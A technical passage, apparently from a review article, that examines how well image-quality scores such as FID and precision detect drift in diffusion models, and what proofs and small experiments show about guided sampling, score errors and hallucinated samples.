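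Vashist and colleagues show that changing the mix of subjects alone can greatly increase FID. They assembled sets of 50,000 real ImageNet photographs and varied how many came from a group of 100 of the 1,000 classes. As that group's share rose from 10% to 90%, FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64, while precision barely changed (0.757 to 0.768). In their benchmark, BigGAN, an older generator with visibly flawed images, has an FID of 6.67. A rise in FID after strong guidance therefore does not establish that any sample has left the support.

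A low FID is also weak evidence of realism. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of StyleGAN, a face generator, and found that one with good but less varied images had about the same FID as one whose images were nearly all broken. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that real ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68, while many recent generators reach 1.5 or lower. These generators do much worse than real images when the comparison also uses features from other networks, so their images are not more realistic than photographs.

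Training a generator directly on FID can also improve its score while making its images worse. In the benchmark by Vashist and colleagues, such training cut the FID of the generator JiT-H from 1.65 to 0.39 but moved its images further from the nearest real ones on average. The same training moved another generator's images closer to real ones.

FID also depends on the number of samples. Measured against the full ImageNet training set, 10,000 photographs from that set have an FID of 4.13, while 50,000 have an FID of 0.85. *HistoFID* (2026) warns that this sample-size bias differs between models, so it can change their ranking for reasons unrelated to image quality.

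### The case that every score is flawed

In the position paper *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue that all current metrics of fidelity (realism) and diversity are flawed. They tested six fidelity scores and six diversity scores, including precision, recall, density and coverage, on artificial data for which they knew how a good score should behave. Some of their 15 checks shift one Gaussian away from another, some add an outlier, and some remove clusters from the generated data or add new ones. Most checks test whether a score moves in the right direction and whether it comes within 0.05 of the ideal value in extreme cases.

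That makes 30 pass-or-fail tests for each score. Density passed 18, coverage 13, precision 11 and recall 9. In some 64-dimensional checks, density reached about 200 for generated data that differed from the real data, although the ideal value should be 1.

In a test especially relevant to drift, Räisä and colleagues made the real and generated data very different in one dimension and identical in many others. None of the twelve scores responded as it should. Most use Euclidean distance, which adds up differences over all dimensions, so random variation in the matching dimensions hides the large difference in the remaining one. The scores also did not stabilize as the datasets grew past 1,000 points.

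Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these scores can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. They accept that an imperfect score can still be useful, and say these may help to rank models if the user checks for known failures. They anticipate the objection that their data are too simple, and reply that a score that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complex data. This reply seems fair for the hidden-fault check but less convincing for the dataset-size check, which uses points spread evenly through overlapping cubes, because image features probably look nothing like that.

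Salvy and colleagues designed Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage partly in response. Clipped Density shrinks every ball that is larger than the median and counts no sample as more than fully realistic. In the outlier example, these limits bring density back from 0.8 to 0.6. The formula then divides by the score real data get on the same test and caps the result at 1. Real points get only 0.67 in the example, so the final figure is 0.9, even though two of the five samples are bad. The three good samples lie in more balls than a typical real point does, which again makes up for the bad ones in the score.

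Similarly, when the data were real images, guided samples from the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 would have scored well above 1 without the cap, because guidance concentrated them where real images were densest.

Only the two clipped scores behaved correctly in every test that Salvy and colleagues chose. They also correlated above 0.8 with how often people mistook generated images for real ones on three of four image collections, but the correlation for faces was not significant. The gains were small on the benchmark by Räisä and colleagues. Clipped Density passed 19 of the 30 tests, one more than density, and Clipped Coverage passed 14, one more than coverage. Two of Clipped Coverage's failures were narrow (0.947 and 0.941, with a threshold of 0.95). A difference of one test means little, because seven results for the older scores changed when Salvy and colleagues reran the benchmark with different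 random seeds.

Vashist and colleagues propose using average distances instead of balls. Their Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. In their distortion test, Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.38 to 34.96 while precision stayed at 1.00. When they changed the mix of classes, Chamfer-Fidelity stayed at about 11.2, as it should, because the images were all real photographs.

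However, these distances have no natural scale. In one comparison, 10,000 real photographs had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.59 and 10,000 images from the generator iMF-XL/2 had 10.50, which would make the generated images more realistic than the real ones. Chamfer-Fidelity is also an average, so many samples close to the data can offset a few that are far away.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) developed a similar pair of scores for text in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*. They found that language models trained on less diverse synthetic maths problems were less accurate.

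### KL divergence from a reference model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the reward-tuning objective compares the tuned model with the original one, also called the reference or base model:

KL(tuned ‖ reference) = average of log(p_tuned(x) / p_ref(x)) over samples x from the tuned model.

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and grows as the tuned model favours samples that the reference would seldom produce.

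Suppose the reference produces a badly distorted image once in a million samples and the tuned model does so once in a hundred, with everything else in the same proportions. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08.

Distorted images have become 10,000 times as common, but the divergence is small because they make up only 1% of the output. The generator that puts 90% of its samples into the largest of the three discs, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, has a KL divergence of about 0.70 from the original distribution. This is more than eight times as large, although none of its samples leaves the support.

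A small KL divergence limits how often such rare samples can occur, but it doesn't measure how far they lie from the data, because distance does not appear in the formula. If the reference gave them zero probability, the divergence would be infinite even if the tuned model produced them only once in a billion samples. But the reference is itself a neural network and usually gives distorted images some small probability. Even frequent distortions add nothing to the divergence if the reference already produces them and tuning leaves their frequency unchanged.

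For diffusion and flow models, the KL divergence between the final samples of the fine-tuned and original models is hard to compute. Developers usually penalise the squared difference between the two models' velocities at each step instead, as Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. With suitable weights, this penalty equals the KL divergence between the whole sampling paths, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the final samples. The bound can be loose because two models can take different paths to the same set of images. Passaro and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the generated distribution itself. At equal reward, this reduced drift from the original model by up to 12% and increased diversity by up to 29%.

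The same penalty weight also affects different models differently. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and worked best at 0.1.

### Reference mismatch

Researchers can also compare a tuned model with real data, but the score then includes faults inherited from the base model. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in real images, 3 in the base model's images and 4 in the tuned model's, with equal spreads. Against real data, the tuned model's FID is 4² = 16 and the base model's is 3² = 9. The FID between the two models is only 1. Subtracting 9 from 16 doesn't isolate the effect of tuning either, because FID squares the difference between means, so the result is 7 rather than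 1.

Jena and colleagues call this problem reference mismatch, a term that covers differences between the base model and the data that the tuning aims at. Such differences can be deliberate. If the base model learned from ordinary web pictures and people prefer polished illustrations, tuning has to move the model away from its base to succeed, and a penalty on that movement hinders it. A score that compares samples with the original pictures would also penalize the new style.

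Their own alternative, the Spectral Distance, ignores any overall shift between the two models and compares only how widely each model's samples spread. This suits their purpose of measuring lost variety, but makes it unsuitable for detecting drift, because a tuned model could move all its samples off the data together and keep the same spread.

Comparing only with the base model has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't count faults the base model already had. To measure how tuning changed realism, an experimenter needs to score both models against the same real images, with the same features and sample size.

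### Which score to use

| Question | Suitable score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What share of samples looks realistic? | Precision or Clipped Density | Wide balls admit slightly drifted samples, and crowded samples can raise Clipped Density |
| How far are samples from real ones on average? | Chamfer-Fidelity | No natural scale |
| Which parts of the data are missing? | Coverage or Chamfer-Coverage | Depends on the number of samples |
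| Has the overall mix of images changed? | FID | Does not show whether realism, variety or subject changed |
| How much did tuning change the model? | KL divergence or FID against the base model | Ignores faults the base model already had |

None of these scores can rule out a few samples far from the data. To check for them, an experimenter has to compare the largest distances from the data among generated samples with the largest among held-out real samples.

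## Proofs about guided sampling with an exact model

It is hard to separate the effect of guidance from the effect of the model's own errors by measuring a real model. Proofs avoid this problem when they are based on the assumption that every score is exact. Any drift that remains must then come from guidance itself or from the size of the steps.

### Why guidance misses its intended target

Researchers designed label guidance to sample from a tilted distribution, in which the density at x is proportional to

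p(x) × p(label | x)^γ.

This distribution is the reward tilt with the log-probability of the label as the reward. A higher γ favours samples that more clearly belong to the class. The score of this distribution is the classifier-free formula, γ × conditional score + (1 − γ) × unconditional score.

This identity holds only for clean data. Diffusion sampling requires the score of the noised target at each noise level, which means tilting the clean data distribution first and then adding noise. Guidance instead tilts the distributions of the class and of the full data after both have been noised, which gives a different result.

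*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives an example simple enough to solve completely. The data as a whole follow a Gaussian with variance 2, the class follows a Gaussian with variance 1, and both have mean 0. The tilted distribution then has variance 2/(γ + 1), which is 0.4 at γ = 4. Adding noise of variance 1 raises this to 1.4. If we add the noise before tilting, the class variance becomes 2 and the overall variance becomes 3, and tilting gives a variance of 1/(4/2 − 3/3) = 1. So at this noise level guidance follows the score of a distribution that is too narrow.

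The final samples are also too narrow, by an amount that depends on the sampler. Without extra guidance, the stochastic sampler DDPM and the deterministic sampler DDIM produce the same distribution. With guidance, the variance is (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1) for DDPM and 2^(1−γ) for DDIM.

| γ | Variance of the tilted target | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
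| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

These formulas assume exact scores and infinitely small steps, so a better network would not remove the mismatch. But the samples only crowd towards the centre of the class, where data are plentiful, so the distribution shifts without any samples leaving the support.

### Two classes with a gap between them

We can test whether the mismatch also pushes samples off the support by using data whose support has an edge. Suppose half the data are distributed uniformly over [1, 2] and half over [−2, −1], and a user asks for the positive class. Every clean sample in [1, 2] belongs to that class with probability 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. The tilted target is therefore uniform over [1, 2] at every γ, so a sampler that matched it would give the same results however strong the guidance.

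Guided samplers do not behave like this, as Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) show in *What does guidance do?* This is because noise blurs the boundary between the classes. When half of the signal is left, the two intervals have shrunk to [0.5, 1] and [−1, −0.5], and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. A noisy sample at 0.75 is in the middle of the positive interval, but it still has about a 19% chance of having come from the negative class. At 1.5 the chance is only about 5%. The probability of the positive class therefore rises to the right, and guidance toward that class pushes the sample to the right.

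The size of the push follows from the score formula, since the score points towards a best guess at the clean sample. Write m₊ and m₋ for the best guesses if the sample came from the positive or the negative class, and q₋ for the probability that it came from the negative one. With guidance, the score points towards

m₊ + (γ − 1) × q₋ × (m₊ − m₋).

For the noisy sample at 0.75, m₊ is 1.5 and m₋ is about −1.42. With γ = 1, the score points towards 1.5. With γ = 4, it points towards about 3.2 (1.5 + 3 × 0.189 × 2.92), well outside the support, even though every score is exact.

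The sampler stops short of 3.2 because it takes a small step and then recomputes. Chidambaram and colleagues follow the path of the deterministic sampler when guidance is very strong. At first the extra push dominates and carries the sample to the right, past the edge of the positive class. There the negative class is so improbable that the tiny q₋ makes the push negligible, even when γ − 1 is large. Only the ordinary pull towards m₊ is left, and for a sample far to the right m₊ is close to 2, the nearest point of the class. By the time the sample gets back to 2, the noise has almost gone. The best guess is then nearly the sample's current position, so the sample hardly moves and stays near the far edge.

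Their theorem makes this precise for any two classes on mirror-image intervals whose densities differ by no more than a fixed factor. For the intervals here, with w = γ − 1, the final sample lies between 2 × (1 − 32/√(ln w)) and 2 with probability at least 1 − exp(−w/512). As γ grows, nearly all the samples gather just inside the edge at 2, so strong guidance greatly reduces their variety but leaves them on the support.

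The theorem's constants make it useless as a guide to ordinary settings. For these intervals, its conditions require a w with about 19,000 digits, and even then it only shows that the samples land between about 1.69 and 2. Chidambaram and colleagues did not look for the smallest γ for which the result holds, and they describe a strength of 25 as extreme in their image experiments.

The effect appears at much lower guidance strengths. They also simulated two unit squares centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with scores estimated closely from random draws, and at γ = 4 the samples already crowded towards the side away from the other class. At higher strengths the average path swung out and came back, as in the proof. Some samples failed to return to the square, which they attribute to numerical instability and errors in the estimated scores. They prove separately that a small score error during this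 excursion can stop a sample from coming back, which makes strong guidance fragile.

*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes the same push in classifier guidance experiments, in which stronger guidance bent the paths further from the region where the classifier is uncertain.

### Why guided paths return to the support

Chidambaram and colleagues worked in one dimension and left open what happens in higher ones. Cao and colleagues took up part of that question. They prove that for every γ of at least 1, and from any starting point, a guided path ends on the support of the requested class:

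distance from the sample to the class → 0 as the noise → 0.

This holds for the deterministic sampler, and with probability 1 for the stochastic one. It also holds for both when they take finite steps, provided the steps are short enough.

Their argument treats the motion of a sample as a balance of forces. Let z be the noisy sample after undoing the shrinkage, so that it is on the same scale as the clean data. For each class c, let m_c be the best guess at the clean sample if it came from that class, and q_c the probability that it did. The velocity of z under the deterministic sampler is

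(1/σ²) × [γ × (m_target − z) − (γ − 1) × sum over all classes of q_c × (m_c − z)],

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The requested class pulls the sample with a strength of γ, and every class, including the requested one, pushes it away with a strength of (γ − 1) × q_c. Since the probabilities q_c add up to 1, we can rearrange the bracket into

(m_target − z) + (γ − 1) × sum over the other classes of q_c × (m_target − m_c).

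The term before the plus sign is the ordinary pull of conditional sampling. The rest is the extra push, which has the same form as it did for the two intervals.

Cao and colleagues show that the pull outweighs the push, even though the push grows with γ and the pull does not. They examine how each of the other classes affects the distance from z to the requested class. If a class is closer to z than the requested one, the push away from it shortens the distance. If a class is about as far away as the requested one, its push may lengthen the distance, but only slightly. A class that is clearly farther away could push z in the wrong direction with some force, but z is then very unlikely to have come from that class. Their bound on that probability contains the factor exp(−1.5/s), where s is the ratio of noise to signal. This factor is about 3 × 10^(−7) when s is 0.1 and about 10^(−65) when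 s is 0.01, so near the end of sampling no realistic γ is large enough to offset it.

What remains is the ordinary pull. Late enough in the run, the distance shrinks at a rate of at least

distance / (4σ²).

As σ² falls to zero, this rate grows without limit, so the distance must go to zero. The stochastic sampler also adds random noise, but the size of the noise stays bounded near the end while the pull keeps growing, so the distance still goes to zero.

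The theorem concerns the limit, but a practical sampler stops slightly before it. How close to the limit it must get depends on γ, and the proof's estimate is very conservative. For γ = 4 and a sample 0.1 away from its class, the inequalities in the proof don't guarantee that the distance is shrinking until about 10^(−8) of the time is left, in a run that lasts 5 units. In their simulations, Cao and colleagues stopped with 0.001 left. They used the three discs described earlier, with the disc around (0.2, 3) as the target, and tried several starting points and strengths with both samplers. The plotted paths ended in the right disc, so actual convergence seems to be much faster than the proof guarantees.

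### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each class fills a bounded, closed and convex region with at least one interior point, and the regions do not touch.
- The requested class has a positive probability, and its density stays above some positive value throughout its region.
- Each step is at most a fraction κ of the time left after it, where κ is below a threshold that depends on the data and on γ.

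The theorem requires an interior point, which is a point with a small ball around it that lies wholly inside the region. A surface with no thickness has no such points, so the theorem does not apply to data that lie exactly on a thin manifold. People usually picture image data this way, and this is the case in which they most often speak of samples leaving the data.

The gap looks easy to close for a flat manifold. If all the classes lie in one flat subspace, the best guesses do too, and every difference m_target − m_c is parallel to the subspace. The extra push then has no perpendicular part, and the sample approaches the subspace at the same rate whatever γ is. With exact scores, guidance therefore cannot increase the perpendicular distance that Yuan and colleagues measure. This argument fails on a curved surface, because the differences between best guesses generally point off the surface.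 The final result might still hold there, but the theorem does not prove it.

Convexity matters because a convex region contains every average of its own points. The best guess m_target is such an average, so the ordinary pull always leads into the region. Classes of photographs are almost certainly not convex, since pixel-by-pixel blends are rarely plausible. Cao and colleagues reply that many image generators work on compressed codes instead of pixels, and that classes often form simpler clusters among these codes. That is plausible, but a simple cluster need not be convex, and a sample inside it must still decode into a realistic picture.

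They also tested non-convex shapes in the plane. Single paths from various starting points again ended on the requested shape. In a larger run, the data were spread evenly over five shapes and 10,000 points started from Gaussian noise. The samples stayed concentrated on the requested shape with both DDIM and DDPM. From these results, they conjecture that the theorem holds without convexity, under mild conditions. They show plots but don't count stray samples. All the shapes are solid areas in two dimensions, so the tests provide little evidence about thin surfaces.

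The conjecture would also need slightly weaker wording. Suppose the requested class is a ring and the only other class is a disc at its centre. At the exact centre, all the forces cancel by symmetry, so a deterministic path that starts there never moves and ends in the wrong class. A random start has zero probability of landing on that point, so the result could still hold for almost every start.

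The classes must also be separate. Labels such as "cat" and "lorry" meet this condition better than text prompts do, because many pictures fit both "a dog" and "a dog on a beach". When classes overlap like this, the other class can remain probable until the end of sampling, and the extra push may not fade.

Whether the data are bounded matters most to the dispute over what causes drift. Chidambaram and colleagues also studied an unbounded case, two Gaussian classes with means 1 and −1 and variance 1. They prove that, as γ grows, nearly all the guided samples for the positive class lie beyond √γ/4, so the samples move outwards without limit. When their equation is solved numerically, the median sample is at about 2.3 for γ = 4 and about 10 for γ = 101, while the tilted target peaks at about 1.4 and 2.5. A value of 10 is nine standard deviations above the class mean, where real data would practically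 never occur.

A Gaussian's support is the whole line, so the samples at γ = 101 have left the data only by the low-density criterion. Still, they can't be explained by score error or coarse steps, the two causes Cao and colleagues give. Their theorem rules out guidance as a cause only for classes with definite boundaries. Where the density tails off gradually, extreme guidance alone can take samples far from the data, although at γ = 4 the median sample is only 1.3 standard deviations from the class mean.

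### How short the steps must be

The two-interval example shows why step size matters. When half the signal is left and γ = 4, the score at 0.75 points towards 3.2, so a DDIM sampler that jumped from there to zero noise in one step would land off the support even though the score is exact. At γ = 1, the same jump would land on 1.5. Small steps avoid the problem because the sampler keeps recomputing q₋, and the push fades before the sample settles.

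In their simulations, Cao and colleagues set κ to 0.1, which limits each late step to about a tenth of the time left after it. They do not give a formula for the largest safe κ, but they note that it may shrink as γ grows. Their bound on the error of a single step contains a term proportional to κ × γ², so doubling γ would require steps a quarter as long to keep that term constant. Because this is an upper bound, real samplers may tolerate longer steps. Still, enough steps for moderate guidance may be too few for strong guidance, and the resulting distortion would look like an effect of guidance.

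### Guidance as denoising plus sharpening

If guided samplers do not draw from the tilted distribution, it is natural to ask what they do instead. Bradley and Nakkiran show that DDPM with guidance combines two familiar operations. The derivation takes one line. In the limit of small steps, DDPM moves a sample along twice the score, while DDIM moves it along the score once. Twice the guided score is

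conditional score + [(2γ − 1) × conditional score + (2 − 2γ) × unconditional score].

The conditional score on its own gives a DDIM step towards the untilted class. The part in brackets is a guided score with strength γ′ = 2γ − 1. Together with DDPM's random noise, it makes one step of Langevin dynamics, which samples from a distribution by repeatedly moving a little way along its score and adding a little noise. Each guided step therefore denoises the sample and then moves it slightly towards a sharper distribution, a scheme known in numerical analysis as a predictor-corrector method.

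At γ = 4, the nudge is toward a tilt of strength 7. The samples don't reach that tilt because one Langevin step per noise level is too few to converge to the sharper distribution. When Bradley and Nakkiran ran several Langevin steps per level in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, the guidance appeared to grow stronger.

This account fits the result of Cao and colleagues. As the noise vanishes, the sharper distribution becomes the tilted target for clean data, whose support lies within the requested class, so by the end both operations target only points within that class. But the account doesn't extend to DDIM, which is more common in practice, and it doesn't identify the distribution of the final samples.

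### What guidance improves on average

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, prove a result that needs neither convex nor separate classes. For almost any data distribution, and from any starting point, guidance with the stochastic sampler lowers the average of

1 / p(label | sample)

compared with ordinary conditional sampling. This average depends heavily on the worst cases. If 99 samples have a label probability of 1 and one has a probability of 0.01, the average is 1.99, so a single misfit nearly doubles it. Guidance must therefore reduce the number or the severity of such misfits. The proof compares guided sampling only with γ = 1, so it does not follow that each further increase in γ helps.

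According to Cao and colleagues, Yuchen Wu and others (2024) had already shown that, for mixtures of Gaussians, guidance raises the probability of the requested label and, with DDIM, also reduces variety.

Neither result limits drift, because a high label probability does not mean that a sample is close to the data. Jiao and colleagues compute the probability with a little noise left, so it is defined even off the support. In the two-interval example, the probability of the positive class is then almost exactly 1 both at 1.5, in the middle of the class, and at 3, one unit outside it.

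## Proofs and small experiments on samplers with an imperfect model

Guided samples end on the support of the requested class when the scores are exact, the steps are small and the classes have definite boundaries. Real samplers use a network's estimate of the score. Errors in that estimate can move samples off the support even without guidance, and guidance can move samples into regions where the errors are largest.

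### Samples in the gaps between clusters

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from three Gaussians on a line, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. No training point lay in the gaps between the three clusters, but a small share of the 100 million samples they drew from the model without guidance did. They call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a peak of the density. They call any sample with practically zero probability under the data a hallucination.

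The exact score changes abruptly between two clusters. Suppose the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and ignore the slight shrinkage of the signal. A noisy point at 1.48 has a 98% chance of having come from the cluster at 1, so the score there is about −92. At 1.52 the odds are reversed and the score is about +92. A neural network tends to learn smooth functions, so it replaces this jump with a gentler slope, which makes its score far too weak near the midpoint. A sample still there when the noise reaches zero stays in the gap between the clusters.

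Training does little to correct the slope. At this noise level, only about one noisy training point in 200 million falls within 0.1 of the midpoint. The training run used about 500,000 points per noise level, so it probably included none from the middle of the gap.

Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the mixture's exact score, which they could compute, and no samples fell in the gaps. This is strong evidence that score error was the cause. Stray samples also became rarer with more training data and with more sampling steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, samples between it and its neighbour became much rarer. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples lay between nearest neighbours, not diagonal ones, even when they rotated the grid.

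Aithal and colleagues found a similar fault in simple pictures. Each training picture had one column each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared with probability 0.5. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated ones did. Blending training pictures pixel by pixel would have produced faint, overlapping shapes, which these pictures did not have. The researchers argue that the interpolation happens among the network's internal features. In a two-dimensional map of those features, pictures with two squares lay between pictures with one square in different positions. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the test on the line.

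They also trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. It still generated hands with missing fingers or with six to eight, so the fault can occur even when the training photographs don't show hands that are small or partly hidden. But nobody can compute the exact score for photographs of hands, so attributing the fault to mode interpolation relies on analogy with the simpler cases.

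In the late steps of sampling, the network's estimate of the clean sample settles for a good sample but keeps changing for a stray one. Aithal and colleagues filtered samples by the variance of this estimate, which removed 95% of the stray points on the line and kept 98% of the good ones. For the shapes, the filter removed 95% of the stray samples and kept 95% of the good ones. For about 130 hand images they had labelled themselves, the rates were 80% and 81%. If 5% of the shape pictures are stray, the filter discards as many good pictures as stray ones.

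The problem gets worse when a model trains on an earlier model's output. After 20 rounds of this on the grid, the 25 clusters had almost merged into one.

### Sharpening the score with guidance

Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, use guidance to restore the sharpness that the network has lost. At each step, a classifier finds the most probable class for the noisy sample, and the sampler adds a multiple of the gradient of that class's log-probability. This class can change between steps. In the example on the line, the network's score just to the right of 1.5 is close to zero, but the exact score for the cluster at 2 alone is about 100, so the added gradient supplies the missing push toward 2.

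They tested the method on Aithal and colleagues' shape pictures, on a second set in which every picture contains one to three copies of a single shape, and on images of hands. For the second set, a generated picture with two kinds of shape counts as a hallucination. Software counted the errors in 10,000 shape pictures, and they checked 1,000 hand images per guidance method by eye. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations that each method removed.

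| Data | Dynamic guidance | Guidance towards a fixed label | Discarding the 10% of samples with the highest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of shape per picture | 74% | 11% | 12% |
| Shapes of Aithal and colleagues | 73% | −2% | 18% |
| Hands | 45% | 18% | 9% |

Discarding 10% of the samples at random would remove about 10% of the hallucinations, so the variance filter did little better than chance on two of the three datasets. It had worked far better for Aithal and colleagues, possibly because they used 1,000 sampling steps for the shapes, while Triaridis and colleagues used 50 for shapes and 25 for hands.

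Guidance towards a fixed label also did badly. Triaridis and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the label and the starting noise, which already determines much of the layout. The sampler must then make large corrections, and they found that the network's error grows with the size of the correction.

Hallucinations have no exact definition on ImageNet, so they measured precision. It was 0.53 without guidance, 0.69 with fixed labels and 0.77 with dynamic guidance at the same strength. But dynamic guidance had an easier task, since each sample could become whichever class it fit. Some classes came up too often as a result, which made FID worse than with fixed labels (25.6 against 17.1). After they rebalanced the classes, FID fell to 15.5, so most of the excess FID came from distribution shift.

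They extended the method to Stable Diffusion 2.1 with text prompts. A language model wrote more specific versions of a vague prompt, such as "a horse lying down in a field" for "a horse in a field", and a second model chose the version closest to the half-finished image. In a study with 18 participants and ten prompts, the share of images marked as faulty fell from 52.7% to 45.3%, a much smaller improvement than on the shapes. The participants received written instructions on what counted as a fault but still differed in how readily they marked one.

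### When a smooth score keeps samples near the surface

Smoothness can also help a model generate new samples. The score that fits a finite training set perfectly is the score of those examples with noise added, and a sampler that followed it exactly would only reproduce them. To generate anything new, a model must depart from that score. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of simple smoothing, which replaces the score at each point with an average over a small window around it.

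Because the score is the gradient of the log-density, averaging the score amounts to averaging the log-density. This differs greatly from averaging the density itself. Suppose that, measured across a flat surface, noisy data follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the window is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging the density widens the profile to √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, which smears samples off the surface. The log-density is −x²/0.02 plus a constant, and averaging it gives

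−(x² + 0.09)/0.02 = −x²/0.02 − 4.5.

The extra −4.5 is the same everywhere, so it disappears when we rescale the density to a total probability of 1, and the profile keeps its standard deviation of 0.1.

Farghly and colleagues prove that this is exact for any flat subspace, where smoothing the score spreads samples only along the subspace. They prove an approximate version for curved surfaces. In their simulations with training points on a curve, widening the window from 0.02 to 0.12 made samples spread out from the training points and fill parts of the curve that had been empty. Smoothing the density instead scattered samples to either side of the curve. Changing the window's shape while keeping the same training points gave samples on different curves.

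These results are compatible with mode interpolation, because a gap in the support can lie along the surface. In the first experiment, all three clusters lie on one line. The stray samples lie on that line too, so their perpendicular distance from it is zero, even though they are off the support in any practical sense. Filling the space between two training points is correct only if the support continues there, which cannot be determined from the training set alone.

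The width of the smoothing window affects which gaps samples can fill. Suppose two training points are 0.1 apart, almost no noise is left, and the score is averaged over a window that reaches 0.05 to either side. The pulls towards the two points cancel everywhere between them, so samples can spread over the whole stretch. If two clusters are one unit apart, the same window weakens the score only within 0.05 of the midpoint. Smoothing therefore fills short gaps more readily than long ones, which fits the finding that stray samples lie between nearest neighbours. It can go wrong by filling real gaps in the support that are no wider than the ordinary spaces between training examples.

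*When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data* (2025) gives a more general condition for an inexact model to keep the support, namely that the directions in which the model is most sensitive to errors run along the data manifold. Near a flat surface, the exact score pulls a sample back with a strength of d/σ², where d is the sample's distance from the surface and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the network's score is wrong by a constant amount b in the perpendicular direction, the error and the pull balance at a distance of σ² × b, which shrinks to zero with the noise. Along the surface there may be no comparable pull, so errors in that direction can persist.

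### An error that matters only under strong guidance

Chidambaram and colleagues prove a second theorem about the two classes spread evenly over [1, 2] and [−2, −1], this time with imperfect scores. However small the allowed average squared error, there are estimates of the conditional and unconditional scores that stay within it but, once guidance is strong enough, put the final sample off the support with probability at least 1 − exp(−w/8), where w = γ − 1.

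Their construction leaves both scores exact up to some point R to the right of the classes. Beyond R, it replaces each score at x with −x, which is the score of pure noise. The deterministic sampler moves a sample at a velocity of x plus the guided score, so beyond R the velocity is

x + γ × (−x) + (1 − γ) × (−x) = 0.

A sample that reaches R therefore stops there. Under strong guidance, nearly every path moves past the edge of the requested class before returning, but with these estimates the path stops in R and never returns.

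The average error stays small because noised training data rarely reach R. Suppose half the signal is left and R = 5. The exact conditional score at 5 is about −5.5, so the estimate of −5 is wrong by about 0.5. But fewer than one in a million noisy samples from the positive class lie beyond 5, so errors there add only about 2 × 10^(−7) to the average squared error at this noise level. Without extra guidance, these errors would be almost harmless, since ordinary samples would hardly ever get there either.

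In this construction, guidance does harm by carrying samples into a region where the network's score estimates are wrong. It does not multiply the error, because far to the right the exact conditional and unconditional scores are nearly equal and both estimates are wrong by nearly the same amount.

The theorem proves that such failures can exist but doesn't show how often they occur in real models. Chidambaram and colleagues chose the faulty scores by hand. They also set R = ln(w)/32, and the frozen sample is off the support only if R exceeds 2, which requires w to be above e^64, or about 6 × 10^27.

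They looked for the same outward swing in trained networks. On handwritten digits, average paths swung out and came back when guidance was strong. The images looked best at γ = 4, the highest strength they tried that did not produce a swing. On ImageNet, the paths did not swing out even at a strength of 25, but above 5 some pixel values left the valid range of 0 to 255. Images with such values are certainly off the support, but this test misses distorted images whose pixel values are all valid. The sampler used only 25 steps, so coarse steps may also have contributed.

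### Why the support theorem needs more than a small average error

Cao and colleagues state that their support theorem still holds if the errors in the score and in the guidance term are uniformly bounded, meaning that they never exceed some fixed size at any point or noise level. The reason is much the same as for the flat surface. At any fixed distance from the requested class, the pull back toward it grows without limit as the noise vanishes, so it eventually exceeds any push from a bounded error.

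Training reduces the average squared error over noised real data but does not bound the error uniformly. A network can have a very low average error and still be badly wrong in places the data rarely reach. Cao and colleagues could not extend the theorem to errors that are small only on average, because guided samples do not follow the distribution of noised data. The distribution of guided samples depends on γ, so the average error over noised data is a poor measure of the network's error on them.

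If guided samples were never more than C times as common as noised data in any region, the model's average squared error on them would be at most C times its training average. In the example with R = 5, fewer than one in a million noised data points lie beyond R, but strong enough guidance sends nearly every path there, so C must be more than a million.

The theorem of Chidambaram and colleagues also limits how far the result of Cao and colleagues could be extended to trained networks. The two classes in the theorem satisfy the conditions that Cao and colleagues place on the data, so no fixed average error can guarantee safety at every γ. An extension would have to require smaller errors at higher γ or assume more about where the errors occur.

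### When the unconditional model is too coarse

The faulty scores in that theorem are wrong only in remote regions. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider an unconditional model that is wrong almost everywhere. They point out that images generated without a label or prompt usually look much worse than those generated with one. They therefore represent the unconditional model as a single Gaussian and the conditional one as a mixture of several.

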